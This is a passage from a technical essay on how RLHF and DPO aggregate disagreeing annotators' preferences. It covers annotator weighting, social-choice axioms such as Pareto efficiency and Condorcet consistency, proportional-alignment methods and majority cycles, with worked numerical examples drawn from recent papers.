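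Annotators may also work on different subjects. PRISM's participants chose their own topics, and Kirk and colleagues found that older people discussed elections and travel more than younger people. Even if every participant has the same total weight, older participants have more influence on the responses about elections that a model trained on these data produces.

Nor does equal weighting make the annotators representative. Among OpenAssistant contributors who answered a survey, 89.1% were men. Giving each of them one vote would still give men 89.1% of the total. To give men and everyone else half each, a developer would have to count each of the others about eight times as much as each man. By Kish's formula, that would reduce the effective number of annotators by about 61%, even if all had contributed equally. (Requiring the final model's answers to reflect the population's proportions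 is a separate condition, on the policy.)

Kirk and colleagues tested how much the choice of participants matters by having different samples each pick one language model for everybody. In their US data, compared with representative samples of 100, samples of 100 white participants tended to pick models that served the population as a whole at least as well but served non-white participants worse. Each person in a sample counted equally, so the difference wasn't caused by giving more weight to people who supplied more comparisons.

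Equal weighting gives annotators a reason to open extra accounts. Conitzer and colleagues discuss false-name-proofness, the requirement that nobody can benefit by taking part under several names. If the tenth annotator in the example split the 110 comparisons among eleven accounts, there would appear to be 20 annotators, eleven of whom preferred long answers. Equal weighting would then give long answers 55% again. Under the pooled loss, annotators gain nothing by splitting their accounts, but they can get more weight under a single name by labeling more comparisons.

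### Should every annotator count equally?

The democratic argument is that people have an equal claim to influence a system that affects them, and that working faster doesn't strengthen that claim. Anthropic hired annotators through Mechanical Turk and Upwork. The Mechanical Turk workers tended to produce data much more quickly and supplied about 80% of it. Pooling the comparisons gave them most of the influence, although nobody had decided that their preferences mattered more.

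Pooling is easier to defend when annotators are estimating the same thing with equal accuracy, because dividing by n_i then discards information. If their accuracy differs, maximum likelihood uses the accuracy weights described earlier, and people who label more comparisons are not necessarily more accurate.

Conitzer and colleagues leave open whether democratic norms should apply to AI training. They suggest a developer might give more weight to experienced or highly rated evaluators, and less to those whom others have influenced.

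Weighting by expertise can change many individual labels. Jha examined 2,885 MultiPref items on which the two experts agreed with each other and so did the two crowdworkers, and found that the experts and crowdworkers chose opposite winners on 9.2% of them. But across the whole dataset, the two experts gave different labels about half the time, so anyone who defers to experts must often still choose which one to follow.

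Developers often judge annotators by their agreement with other people, which can penalize sincere dissent. 3D Arena flags users whose votes depart too far from the consensus to be explained by chance. Someone like the tenth annotator could easily fail this test, and would be more likely to fail after labeling more comparisons. The benefit of such filtering is also uncertain. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), OpenAI reported that leaving out workers with lower agreement rates didn't improve the reward model.

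Checking whether annotators agree with themselves is fairer to minorities than checking whether they agree with each other. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) recommends excluding or down-weighting answers that reflect no real preference, and looks for them by testing whether an annotator responds consistently to equivalent questions. In its analysis of two datasets, removing highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's judgment of harm on 18.6% of prompts. The inconsistent answers leaned in particular directions, so removing them changed the outcome as well as reducing noise. Equal weighting would give these annotators as much influence as anyone else.

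The argument about dependence is also statistical. If the errors of k annotators have correlation ρ with one another, their average is as precise as that of k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent annotators. With a correlation of 0.5, five annotators are as precise as about 1.7 independent ones. This could matter because OpenAI's summarization workers discussed difficult comparisons in a shared chat room. But the formula applies to errors about a common truth. If five people talk and all come to prefer short answers, they are still five people, and the democratic case for counting each of them remains.

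Another reason to weight annotators unequally is that some people have more at stake. Ouyang and colleagues suggest giving more weight to annotators from a minority group when a text disproportionately affects that group. In the earlier college-advice example, where 80% of annotators preferred an answer that left out the Pell Grant, each of the other 20% would need more than four times the weight of a majority annotator for the answer that mentioned it to receive the higher reward.

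## Axioms for the final policy, and what DPO satisfies

Giving some annotators more weight can raise the reward for mentioning the Pell Grant, but the trained model may still usually leave the grant out if the reference policy usually did. So an axiom can hold for the reward but fail for the policy.

For two responses a and b, the optimal policy satisfies

π(a)/π(b) = [π_ref(a)/π_ref(b)] · exp((r(a) − r(b))/β).

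Suppose every annotator prefers a to b and a's reward is 2 higher, but the reference policy assigns probability 0.01 to a and 0.60 to b. At β = 1, training multiplies the odds of a against b by e², or about 7.4. Since b started out 60 times as likely as a, it is still about eight times as likely after training. Training makes a more likely than b only if β is below 2/log 60, or about 0.49. Xiao and colleagues note that the response with the highest reward becomes the most probable when β is small enough.

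This can also happen with rewards fitted to real disagreements. In the five-annotator profile, three annotators rank the responses a, b, c and two rank them b, c, a, so all five prefer b to c. The Bradley–Terry fit gives b a reward 1.55 higher than c's, which multiplies b's odds against c by 4.7 at β = 1. If the reference policy makes c more than 4.7 times as likely as b, the trained policy still favors c.

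### Restating the axioms for random answers

*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls a policy Pareto efficient if a is at least as likely as b whenever every annotator prefers a to b. A more lenient version compares how much training raises each probability. A stricter version, ex post efficiency, requires that the policy never answer b. The table shows which versions hold for RLHF with a KL penalty, an unrestricted Bradley–Terry reward and the same number of comparisons for every pair.

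| Axiom | Condition on the policy | RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto efficiency, by probability | π(a) ≥ π(b) if everyone prefers a to b | can fail |
| Pareto efficiency, by increase | π(a)/π_ref(a) ≥ π(b)/π_ref(b) if everyone prefers a to b | holds |
| Ex post efficiency | π(b) = 0 if everyone prefers a to b | fails if π_ref(b) > 0 |
| Monotonicity | moving a up in a ranking never lowers π(a) | holds |
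| Condorcet consistency | π(a) = 1 if a is the Condorcet winner | can fail |
| Condorcet consistency, weaker form | a is the most likely response if it is the Condorcet winner | can fail |

Comparing the probabilities of individual responses can be too demanding for text. A detailed answer can have thousands of wordings, each very improbable, while "yes" has only one. Requiring every detailed wording to be more likely than "yes" would make little sense, even if everyone preferred detail. Comparing the total probability of all the wordings of each answer would be more reasonable, but that requires deciding which responses give the same answer.

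Monotonicity survives the KL penalty because it compares a response's probability before and after a change, with the same reference policy both times. The optimal policy gives a the probability

π(a) = 1 / Σ [π_ref(x)/π_ref(a)] · exp(−(r(a) − r(x))/β), summed over all x.

Noothigattu and colleagues proved that moving a up can't reduce its reward lead over any x. So no term in the sum can rise, and π(a) can't fall.

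Maximal lotteries, the rule that answers at random when majorities form a cycle, fail this axiom. Suppose 35% of annotators rank three responses a, b, c, 30% rank them b, c, a, 25% rank them c, a, b, and 10% rank them c, b, a. The majorities form a cycle, and the lottery gives each response a probability proportional to the majority margin between the other two, so a gets 37.5%. If the last group moves a above b, the margin between a and b doubles, which raises c's probability and lowers a's to 30%, even though a has only gained support.

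Some of these definitions are easy to satisfy. A policy that ignores the annotators and chooses uniformly at random meets both monotonicity and Pareto efficiency by probability. Kim and colleagues also list RLHF as satisfying both, but they leave out the KL penalty, so their version of RLHF always answers with the Borda winner.

Condorcet consistency already fails for the reward, because the Bradley–Terry fit can rank a Condorcet winner second. The KL penalty adds another obstacle, because with finite rewards no response can reach probability 1 unless the reference policy gives every other response probability zero. *Regularization in the Axiomatic Approach to Learning from Human Preferences* proves that the Borda rule behind RLHF still fails key axioms with the penalty. The penalty does improve the axiomatic properties of Nash learning from human feedback, which optimizes a policy directly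 against pairwise preferences. According to *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026), Korkmaz showed that the penalized version satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives and a regularized form of Pareto efficiency.

### DPO with an unrestricted policy

With an unrestricted policy, DPO's implicit reward, β log(π/π_ref), equals the reward that RLHF fits, up to a constant for each prompt. The ratio π/π_ref under DPO therefore ranks the responses to a prompt in the same order as RLHF's reward.

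DPO therefore also ranks by Borda score, but only in terms of these ratios. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) states this result for annotators with different rewards.

Because of the reference policy, DPO's most common answer can differ from the Borda winner. In the five-annotator profile, suppose the reference policy answers a 60% of the time, b 10% and c 30%. With β = 1, DPO produces a policy that answers a 73% of the time, b 16% and c 11%. The majority's favorite, a, is still the most common answer, although training increased b's probability by the largest factor. A developer who checked only the most common answer could therefore conclude that DPO had followed the majority, when the reference policy was responsible. Lowering β to 0.1 reduces the reference policy's influence, and the trained policy then answers b about 78%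 of the time.

### DPO with a log-linear policy

When the policy is restricted, DPO can violate Pareto efficiency even in terms of ratios. Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, compare the statistical accuracy of RLHF and DPO for log-linear policies, which have the form

π_θ(y|x) = exp(θ · ψ(x,y)) / Z_θ(x).

Here ψ(x,y) is a fixed feature vector and Z_θ(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. From this definition, the linear impossibility theorem extends to DPO in three steps:

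1. Suppose the reference policy is also log-linear in the same features, with parameter vector θ₀. Then log(π_θ/π_ref) equals (θ − θ₀) · ψ(x,y) plus a term that depends only on the prompt.
2. That term cancels when DPO compares two responses to the same prompt. The difference in implicit reward between w and l is φ · (ψ(x,w) − ψ(x,l)), where φ = β(θ − θ₀).
3. If θ can be any vector, so can φ. The DPO loss is then the Bradley–Terry loss for a linear reward with parameter vector φ, so the two losses have the same minimizers.

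Ge and colleagues' theorem therefore applies to DPO's implicit reward, which can violate both Pareto efficiency and PMC. In the earlier six-response example with ε = 0.01, DPO gives c′ a slightly lower implicit reward than c, although every annotator prefers c′. With θ₀ = 0, the reference policy is uniform, so DPO also makes c′ less likely than c, by about 7% at β = 0.1.

Limiting the length of θ can also cause a violation of Pareto efficiency. If θ₀ = 0, β = 0.1 and θ can't be longer than 10, then φ can't be longer than 1, and Pareto efficiency fails in Hollender and Kraiczy's one-annotator example. Lowering β tightens the limit on φ.

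The derivation has two limits. First, if the reference policy is not log-linear in the same features, each comparison includes a fixed offset, −β log[π_ref(w)/π_ref(l)], and the theorem no longer applies directly. Nika and colleagues' formula omits the factor β from this offset. Second, language models generate responses one token at a time, with a separate normalizing constant at each step. These constants depend on the earlier tokens and don't cancel between responses, so the policy over whole responses isn't log-linear even when a developer trains only the final layer.

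### What DPO aims at when annotators differ

Shirali and colleagues assume that people belong to types, each with its own reward function, and that a single policy must serve everyone. They aim to maximize the average reward across types because comparisons reveal each type's rewards only up to an added constant. Adding 10 to all of one type's rewards changes none of its choices, but it can change which type is worst off, and so which response is best for the worst-off type. They prove that, under mild conditions, only a weighted sum of the types' rewards (plus a constant) avoids this problem. Equal weights are a further choice, and they acknowledge that a policymaker might give disadvantaged people more weight.

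DPO doesn't maximize this average. Its derivation assumes that the population's win rate is σ of the average reward difference, but the true win rate is the average of σ over the types. In one of their examples, 90% of people assign a reward of 0.5 to response a and 1 to response b. The other 10% find b offensive and assign 0.5 to a and −10 to b. The average reward is 0.6 higher for a, yet b wins 56% of comparisons. With a uniform reference policy and β = 0.1, DPO answers b 92% of the time, while the policy that is best for the average reward answers a 99.8% of the time.

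Another example concerns the length of summaries:

| Type (a third of people each) | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| B | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

DPO very slightly favors medium summaries, even though they have the lowest average reward. With β = 1 and a uniform reference policy, it gives medium summaries 33.6% and the others 33.2% each, whereas the best policy for the average reward gives medium summaries 26% and the others 37% each. In this example, DPO's main fault is that it barely responds to the strong preferences of types A and B.

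Shirali and colleagues also estimated the rewards of political groups from 1,519 Pew Research Center survey questions. For 306 questions, changing how often the data include each answer option could change the Borda ranking, and for 136 of those it could change the top option. For half of the 306 questions, moving less than 23% of the sampling probability was enough to change the ranking.

### What information about annotators changes

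A developer can't tell from anonymous win rates which response has the highest average reward. Shirali and colleagues examined how much more the developer would need to know.

Knowing that the same person made two comparisons already helps. If people of the same type would give inconsistent answers to a repeated question, the developer can estimate how much the types differ by comparing how often one person's answers match with how often two strangers' answers match. The method, called first-order corrected DPO, replaces the predicted win rate σ(h) with

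σ(h) + (α/2) · σ″(h) · V,

where h is the difference in implicit reward, V is the estimated variance of the reward difference across types, and α sets the strength of the correction. The theory suggests α = 1, but larger values worked better in their simulations. The example with the offensive response suggests a reason. The formula for V gives 0.67 at the true average rewards, while the actual variance is 10.9, because the logistic curve is almost flat for people with very strong preferences. α would have to be about 9 for the true averages to match the observed win rate.

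DPO can recover the best policy if someone from each type judges every pair and training uses only the unanimous judgments. Suppose there are n equally common types, and let Δ_u be type u's reward for b minus its reward for a. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the odds that all n choose b rather than all choosing a are the product of the individual odds, exp(Σ Δ_u). So among unanimous judgments, b wins with probability σ(n · average Δ). Multiplying h by n in the DPO loss makes its predictions match this probability.

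This discards a lot of data. In the summary example, the three types agree on medium versus long summaries only 9.4% of the time, and when they agree, they choose the long one 73% of the time. Shirali and colleagues proved that, with more than three types, every consistent loss of this kind must ignore all comparisons on which the types disagree. The method also depends on people sometimes choosing the response they like less. If types with opposite preferences always answered according to them, they would never agree, leaving nothing to train on.

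Shirali and colleagues tested the approach on Llama-3-8B with three simulated types who preferred long, short or medium-length text. DPO trained on anonymous labels agreed with the average reward on 67.4% of test pairs, and DPO trained on unanimous labels agreed on 71.7%. For separate reward models, the figures were 89.6% and 93.9%. But the simulation kept drawing new answers for each pair until all three types agreed, so these results don't show the effect of losing data when disagreements are discarded. To waste less data, they suggest fitting a reward model for each type, averaging the rewards and using the average to relabel the data for DPO.

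### Axioms that preserve disagreement

A policy could reproduce the range of people's preferences instead of maximizing an average. Xiao and colleagues propose three axioms for this purpose and apply them to the distribution p(y) proportional to exp(r(y)), which they treat as the output of reward modeling.

*Preference matching* requires the rule to return a distribution p that satisfies p(a)/(p(a) + p(b)) = P(a ≻ b) for every pair of responses, if one exists. Such a distribution exists exactly when a Bradley–Terry model fits all the win rates, and the fitted rewards then produce it. For example, if preferences between two responses split 60 to 40, p gives them 60% and 40%.

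The final RLHF policy generally doesn't satisfy the axiom, because it also depends on β and the reference policy. If β = 0.1 and the reference policy gives even odds, the 60 to 40 split becomes 98 to 2. Xiao and colleagues recommend replacing the KL penalty with an entropy bonus of weight 1, which makes the final policy equal to p.

*Preference equivalence* requires equal probabilities for responses that annotators prefer equally. The published definition is too broad because it counts two responses as equally preferred if, after they are swapped, some relabeling restores the original profile. Swapping them back always does this, so every pair qualifies. A workable version would require a relabeling that turns one response into the other and leaves the profile unchanged. In a three-response majority cycle with equal-sized groups of annotators, moving every label one place along the cycle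 does this. RLHF's rewards satisfy this version when the best fit is unique, but the final policy keeps any imbalance the reference policy had between the two responses.

*Group preference matching* is meant for populations that no single Bradley–Terry model fits. The developer divides the annotators into groups that each fit a Bradley–Terry model and finds each group's matching distribution. The target is the average of these distributions, weighted by group size. Xiao and colleagues show that RLHF fails this axiom. If every annotator forms a separate group, the target is the share of annotators who rank each response first. For the five-annotator profile, the target is 60% for a and 40% for b, whereas the fitted rewards give 38%, 51% and 11% for a, b and c.

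They also state, incorrectly, that every valid grouping leads to the same target. Suppose one annotator ranks the responses a, b, c and another ranks them c, b, a. If they form one group, they split evenly on every pair, so the target gives each response one third. If they form two groups, the target gives a and c one half each and b nothing. The proof relies on a group's matching distribution being the average of its members' distributions, which isn't true here. The axiom therefore needs a rule for choosing the groups, such as grouping annotators by their first choice, which Xiao and colleagues suggest as an approximation.

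### Answers in proportion to first choices

Kim and colleagues aim for the same proportions but use only pairwise win rates. Their method has to satisfy monotonicity, Pareto efficiency by probability and two new axioms:

- Population-proportional alignment: each response's probability must be at least α times the share of annotators who rank it first. The positive number α can depend on the profile, and α = 1 means exact proportionality.
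- Population-bounded manipulability: if a share w of annotators rank a response first, they can't raise its probability above γ₁w + γ₂ by misreporting their preferences, where γ₁ is positive and γ₁ + γ₂ = 1.

Choosing a random annotator and returning their favorite response satisfies all four axioms, with α = 1. But win rates don't determine how many annotators rank each response first. If a third of annotators rank the responses a > b > c, a third b > a > c and a third c > a > b, the win rates are the same as when two thirds rank them a > b > c and one third c > b > a.

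Win rates do limit the share of annotators who can rank a response first. Everyone who ranks a first prefers it to every other response, so that share can't exceed a's lowest win rate, u(a). Kim and colleagues' method gives each response a probability proportional to u. In the five-annotator profile, the u values for a, b and c are 0.6, 0.4 and 0, so the policy gives a 60% of the time and b 40%, exactly the shares of annotators who rank them first. The match is less exact for the earlier profile of 23 voters, as the table shows.

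| Response | Rank it first | Lowest win rate | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 35% | 8/23 | 28% |
| B | 39% | 11/23 | 38% |
| C | 26% | 10/23 | 34% |

Every response receives a probability of at least 1/Σu times its share of first choices, and 1/Σu is 0.79 here. Kim and colleagues proved that no method based on win rates can guarantee a factor above 2/m for every profile of m responses. Their method achieves this limit because the u values of any two responses add up to at most 1, so all m values add up to at most m/2 and 1/Σu is at least 2/m.

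The method also satisfies ex post efficiency, because a response that everyone likes less than some alternative has a u value of zero. But near-copies can distort the proportions. If the developer adds a copy of response *a* to the five-annotator profile and annotators split evenly between the two, *a* and its copy each have a u value of 0.5. Their combined probability is then 71%, although the share of annotators who rank one of them first is still 60%.

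The limit on manipulation is (w + 1)/2. Kim and colleagues give an example in which 30% of annotators rank the responses a, b, c, 45% rank them b, a, c and 25% rank them c, a, b. RLHF without a KL penalty always answers a, but if the 45% falsely report b, c, a, it always answers b. Under the new method, the same lie raises b's probability from 36% to 45%, the share of annotators who rank b first.

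### The conflict with choosing a Condorcet winner

No policy can satisfy both proportional alignment and Condorcet consistency. If annotators split 60 to 40 between two responses, Condorcet consistency requires the policy to always choose the majority's favorite, while proportional alignment requires it to sometimes choose the other. Kim and colleagues therefore add an adjustable parameter κ and make each response's probability proportional to u · exp(κu). (They call this parameter β, but it is unrelated to the β in the KL penalty.) In the five-annotator profile, a's probability rises from 60% at κ = 0 to 92% at κ = 10. As κ goes to infinity, the method becomes the maximin voting rule, which always chooses a Condorcet winner if one exists.

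PMC fails for every finite κ. Suppose 30% of annotators rank the responses a > b > c, 10% rank them b > c > a, 30% rank them c > a > b and 30% rank them c > b > a. The majority ranking is c > a > b, but b's lowest win rate is 0.4 and a's is 0.3, so b is more likely than a at every finite κ. At κ = 0, b gets 31% although only 10% of annotators rank it first. Kim and colleagues count PMC as satisfied in the limit of infinite κ, but only because a and b are then tied at zero and their definition allows ties.

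### How the proportional method performed

Kim and colleagues first used 1,297 people's rankings of 20 movies. For each policy, they measured how often people would prefer a movie from it to one chosen uniformly at random, and the largest α it achieved.

| Method | Win rate | Achieved α |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF without a KL penalty | 77.8% | 0 |
| Proportional, κ = 0 | 59.9% | 0.49 |
| Proportional, very large κ | 77.8% | 0 |

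They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small language model, using simulated annotators. One test asked about favorite colors, with ten possible answers. The other two used 52,000 general prompts and split the annotators 80 to 20, one between elementary school and PhD students, the other between those who wanted a friendly style and those who wanted an unfriendly one. The win rate here is measured against the original model.

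| Test | Proportional (κ = 0), win rate | DPO, win rate | Proportional, α | DPO, α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colors | 61.6% | 85.7% | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| Expertise | 76.1% | 77.0% | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Style | 84.0% | 84.8% | 0.50 | 0.38 |

The trained models performed well below what the theory predicts. The exact method guarantees an α of at least 0.2 with ten responses, and α should reach 1 with two groups. An α of 0.50 means one group's preferred style appeared only half as often as its share of the population required. Kim and colleagues attribute part of the weaker trade-off in the last two tests to errors by GPT-4.1, which classified the answers.

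Proportional answers also may not reach the people who want them. In the college-advice example, an exactly proportional model would mention the Pell Grant to a random 20% of students, so a low-income student would have an 80% chance of not hearing about it.

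## Do the violations matter in practice?

RLHF has produced widely used chatbots, even though the Bradley–Terry fit violates the majority axioms. Xiao and colleagues call this a paradox. Their explanation is that developers usually pay for only one label per pair of responses, and with such data the fit satisfies two of those axioms. There are other reasons to doubt that the violations matter: annotators rarely agree unanimously, the counterexamples may be contrived, and axioms written for elections may not suit model training.

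### One label per pair

Xiao and colleagues assume that exactly one annotator compares each pair of responses to a prompt. Different people may judge different pairs, and the labels may form a cycle. They prove that, under this assumption and with unrestricted rewards, the fit satisfies PMC and Condorcet consistency.

The proof is the same as for majority labels. Each share P(a ≻ b) in the loss is now 0 or 1, so the fit ranks responses by the number of comparisons they win.

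In this theorem, the "majority" on each pair is one person's label. Suppose 60% of a population prefer a to b, 60% prefer a to c, and the developer asks a different random person about each pair. Response a wins both labels only 36% of the time. Against eight rivals that it beats 60 to 40, it would win all eight labels less than 2% of the time.

In the five-annotator profile, three people rank the responses a, b, c and two rank them b, c, a. If an annotator is drawn at random to label each pair, b wins both its comparisons 40% of the time and a wins both 36% of the time. In the remaining 24%, the labels form a cycle and all three responses get the same reward. The theorem holds in every case, but b comes first more often than a, the population's Condorcet winner.

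Averaging over many such datasets recovers the Borda count, because each response's expected number of wins equals its total win share in the original profile. A reward model does some of this averaging because its parameters are shared across prompts. If a thousand prompts involve much the same choice, the model is in effect trained on a 60 to 40 split and can rank b first again.

InstructGPT's contractors each ranked all the responses they saw for a prompt. When one person supplies every label for a prompt, the unrestricted fit returns that person's ranking. The rule is then a random dictatorship, in which chance decides whose preferences prevail. It never contradicts a unanimous preference, but it can contradict a majority preference. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) proves that random dictatorships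 give nobody a reason to misreport when utilities are linear in fixed features.

Pareto efficiency can fail when each pair of responses gets only one label. Xiao and colleagues give the example of an annotator who prefers a to b, b to c and c to a. The fit gives all three the same reward, although the only label for a and b favors a. The failure can also occur when every annotator is consistent. Suppose half the population ranks four responses a, b, x, y and the other half ranks them x, y, a, b, so everyone prefers a to b. If a random person labels each pair, b gets a higher reward than a in one dataset in 16. This happens only when people from the first half compare b with x and y, and people from the second half compare a with x and y. In another one in four datasets, a and b tie.

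The theorem would hold even if annotators chose at random, so it can't explain why RLHF works well. Halpern and colleagues offer a simpler explanation, that these methods have succeeded on tasks where evaluators largely agree. Xiao and colleagues call the agreement with the axioms "largely incidental", a by-product of annotation costs.

### Unanimity among people and among principles

With many annotators, at least one will disagree with the rest on almost every pair of responses. If 90% of a population prefer a to b, the chance that 40 randomly chosen people (about as many as OpenAI hired for InstructGPT) all prefer a is only 1.5%. Hollender and Kraiczy accept that unanimity becomes unlikely with many annotators.

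Pareto efficiency is nevertheless a very weak requirement, and a rule that violates it can also overrule large majorities. In the six-response example, the linear fit contradicts a unanimous preference because that comparison has little influence on the loss. It would also contradict a 95% majority on the same pair, because a split vote pulls the fit toward the preferred order even less than a unanimous one.

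Unanimity should also be much more common when the voters are written principles. Anthropic asked annotators to judge how helpful, honest and harmless responses were, and its later method, Constitutional AI, guides comparisons with a written set of principles. If each principle is a voter, the vote is unanimous when one response is better on every principle. A Pareto violation then means that the reward model favors the worse response, such as one that is both less helpful and more toxic. Ge and colleagues' counterexample needs only two types of voter, so two principles with different weights are enough to produce a violation.

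Hollender and Kraiczy don't measure how often principles agree. If the principles were unrelated, three would agree on a quarter of pairs, but ten would agree on only 0.2%. Overlap between principles would raise these figures, but a long constitution would make unanimity rare again.

Small panels of people also agree often enough to test the axiom, as Nasipuri and colleagues did with five-person rankings of AI-written statements.

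### How much people disagree

The counterexamples require annotators with different preferences, and surveys find that people's preferences often differ. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 everyday prompts and chose among four responses, some of which expressed opposing values. Preferences varied widely within every country. The answers of 21 language models varied much less, and their English answers matched only 41% of people's preference scores.

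This finding suggests that the set of responses can matter more than the voting rule. When the researchers drew four responses from a model, 60% to 80% of the sets contained none that favored tradition, or none that favored economic and physical security, and no rule can select a response that isn't in the set. Asking the model for four responses with diverse values raised the share of sets with a traditional response from 15% to 60%. But more varied sets give annotators more to disagree about, which makes the choice of rule more important.

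Annotators can disagree about which response is best and still agree on which responses are acceptable. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) examined 107 prompts with three annotators each. On 79.4% of them, at least two thirds of the annotators accepted more than one response. Ranking the wrong acceptable response first may do little harm on such prompts. Even so, the counting method changed the overall order. Counting only the winner ranked three responses A, B, C, while counting every response with two-thirds support put B ahead of A.

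### Are majority cycles common?

*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that, without ties, a reward function can agree with every majority preference exactly when those preferences contain no cycle. It also proves that, with three or more annotators, the probability of a cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of responses grows. In the paper's model, each response has a fixed weight, and each annotator ranks the responses from the top down, choosing each next response with probability proportional to its weight.

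The case of equal weights has a short proof. Three annotators who rank three responses at random produce a cycle with probability 1/18. If we split n responses into separate groups of three, the groups are independent, so the probability that none contains a cycle is (17/18)^(n/3). The probability of a cycle is therefore at least 16% for nine responses and 99.7% for 300.

In this theorem, the number of annotators stays fixed while the number of responses grows. If the weights differ, a large enough sample of annotators would show no cycles, because most of the population prefers the response with the higher weight in every pair. The cycles arise from asking too few people about too many responses. They may well occur in training data, but the theorem doesn't show that a population's preferences are cyclic. Liu and colleagues also estimate that about 6% of the ways to divide a population among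 the six rankings of three responses create a cycle. The 6% is a share of possible populations, and real populations needn't be spread evenly among them.

Frequent cycles would make violations of the majority axioms less common, because PMC doesn't apply to a profile with a cycle. Condorcet winners also become rare in Liu and colleagues' model, where the probability that one exists with three annotators falls roughly in proportion to 1/√n. A developer with such data would seldom violate Condorcet consistency, but any reward they chose would overrule some majority.

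Measured cycle rates vary with the subject and the kind of voter. *TASTE* (2026), a dataset of designers' judgments of AI-generated graphics, reports cycle rates for all nine criteria at or below the 21.1% expected from random rankings. It concludes that the designers share a weak common ordering and don't form factions. But the rates can't rule out factions, because when there are two of unequal size, the larger wins every contest and no cycle occurs. The five-annotator profile consists of two such factions and has no cycle, yet the Bradley–Terry fit to it still violates PMC.

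*Beyond Arrow* (2026) treats performance metrics as voters that rank language models, and finds a cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects of MMLU, an exam-style benchmark. A subject counted if any three metrics produced a cycle among any three models, and the metrics measure very different things, including accuracy, running time and output length. The result may be more relevant to combining written principles than to combining people's preferences.

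Neither study measures cycles among people comparing chatbot responses. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) constructs its own cyclic data of this kind by judging each pair of responses on a different criterion. Some developers also remove cycles. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) corrects or down-weights labels whose cycles contradict a trusted reward model, so the cleaned data would contain fewer cycles than the annotators produced.

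### Why few datasets allow a test

Finding a PMC violation requires at least three responses to the same prompt, several people's judgments of every pair, and a record of each separate judgment. Few datasets have all of these. Jha reports that each PRISM conversation has one participant, so no two people rate the same item. Zhang, Milli and colleagues' dataset has at least ten annotators for 2,582 sets of responses, but annotators choose only one favorite from each set. Choosing a favorite from four responses reveals three of an annotator's six pairwise preferences. The Habermas Machine rankings meet the conditions, though with only five people and four statements per question.

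Jha's study shows that stable overall results are weak evidence that disagreements don't matter. Experts and crowdworkers chose opposite winners on some items, but both groups' labels produced the same ranking of six language models. Resampling the items changed at least one model's position 28% of the time. With ten models, Jha predicts a change 86% of the time. Jha expects disagreements to affect reward models too, because they learn from individual labels, but did not test this.

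Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should check whether labels reflect preferences before deciding how to combine them. Their reason is that people often answer questions on which they have no opinion, or form a preference on the spot from whatever seems relevant at that moment.

The majority axioms still matter when some answers are random. Suppose half the answers in the five-annotator profile are coin flips. Response a then beats b and c by 55 to 45, and b beats c by 75 to 25. The total win shares are 1.10 for a and 1.20 for b, so the fit still puts b first and violates PMC. The noise also hides the unanimous preference for b over c, which makes Pareto efficiency harder to test. Biased answers are more damaging because they can change which response has the majority.

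### Do election axioms suit model training?

Dai and Fleisig list four differences between elections and RLHF:

| | Election | RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Alternatives | A fixed, finite list | Samples from an endless space of prompts and responses |
| Input | Fixed voters, who often rank every candidate | Evaluators, not always representative, who compare some of the responses |
| Goal | One winner or a few | A reward for any response, including new ones |
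| Evaluation | Axioms, or the utility lost by the choice | Accuracy on new responses, or the quality of the resulting policy |

They argue that some axioms may not carry over. In their view, majority consistency has no clear translation because the aim is no longer to choose one winner. Strategic voting is also less of a concern when there are so many responses and no individual can change the reward model much.

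The first objection is weaker when applied to the final policy. With a small β, training can put nearly all the probability on one response, as it does with b in the five-annotator profile, so training does produce a winner.

Dai and Fleisig restate other axioms to fit RLHF. Their version of unanimity covers unseen responses and annotators, and ignores small differences. If everyone's reward for a is more than ε above their reward for b, the learned reward must also be more than ε higher for a. This partly answers the objection that the counterexamples depend on trivial differences. In the six-response example, everyone values c′ only 0.01 more than c, so the mistake would not violate this axiom if ε were 0.1. The version with 1,000 near-copies of the other responses would still violate it, because everyone values c′ a full unit more than c but the fitted reward for c′ is 0.70 lower.

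Their version of Condorcet consistency replaces the majority with an average. If the population's average reward is more than ε higher for one response than another, the learned reward must be too. This can require a developer to overrule a majority. In an earlier example, a won 60% of comparisons although the average reward was 1.46 higher for b. For any ε below 1.46, the restated axiom requires b to rank above a, but the averages can't be determined from win rates alone.

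A reward model must generalize, but testing whether it does still involves choosing a voting rule. The usual test is accuracy, the share of new comparisons in which the reward model scores the chosen response higher. The most accurate ranking is the one that disagrees with the fewest comparisons, and Kemeny's rule returns that ranking. In the five-annotator profile, the majority ranking has an accuracy of 73% and the Bradley–Terry ranking 67%. A developer who selects reward models by accuracy is therefore using a majority standard to judge models trained by a Borda-like rule.

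Dai and Fleisig don't recommend abandoning axioms. They divide preference learning into generalizing to new responses and combining conflicting preferences, and say that research has concentrated almost entirely on generalizing. Axioms remain useful for combining preferences because they don't require a correct answer to compare against. Which axioms matter depends on the decision. A developer can adapt a chatbot's tone to each user without a vote, but a rule that applies to all users requires a way to settle disagreements.

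### The missing test on deployed models

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have trained a model of the size companies deploy with an axiom-satisfying objective and compared its behavior with that of a model trained by ordinary RLHF or DPO. The experiments in earlier sections used small language models, simulated annotators or linear rewards on fixed embeddings.

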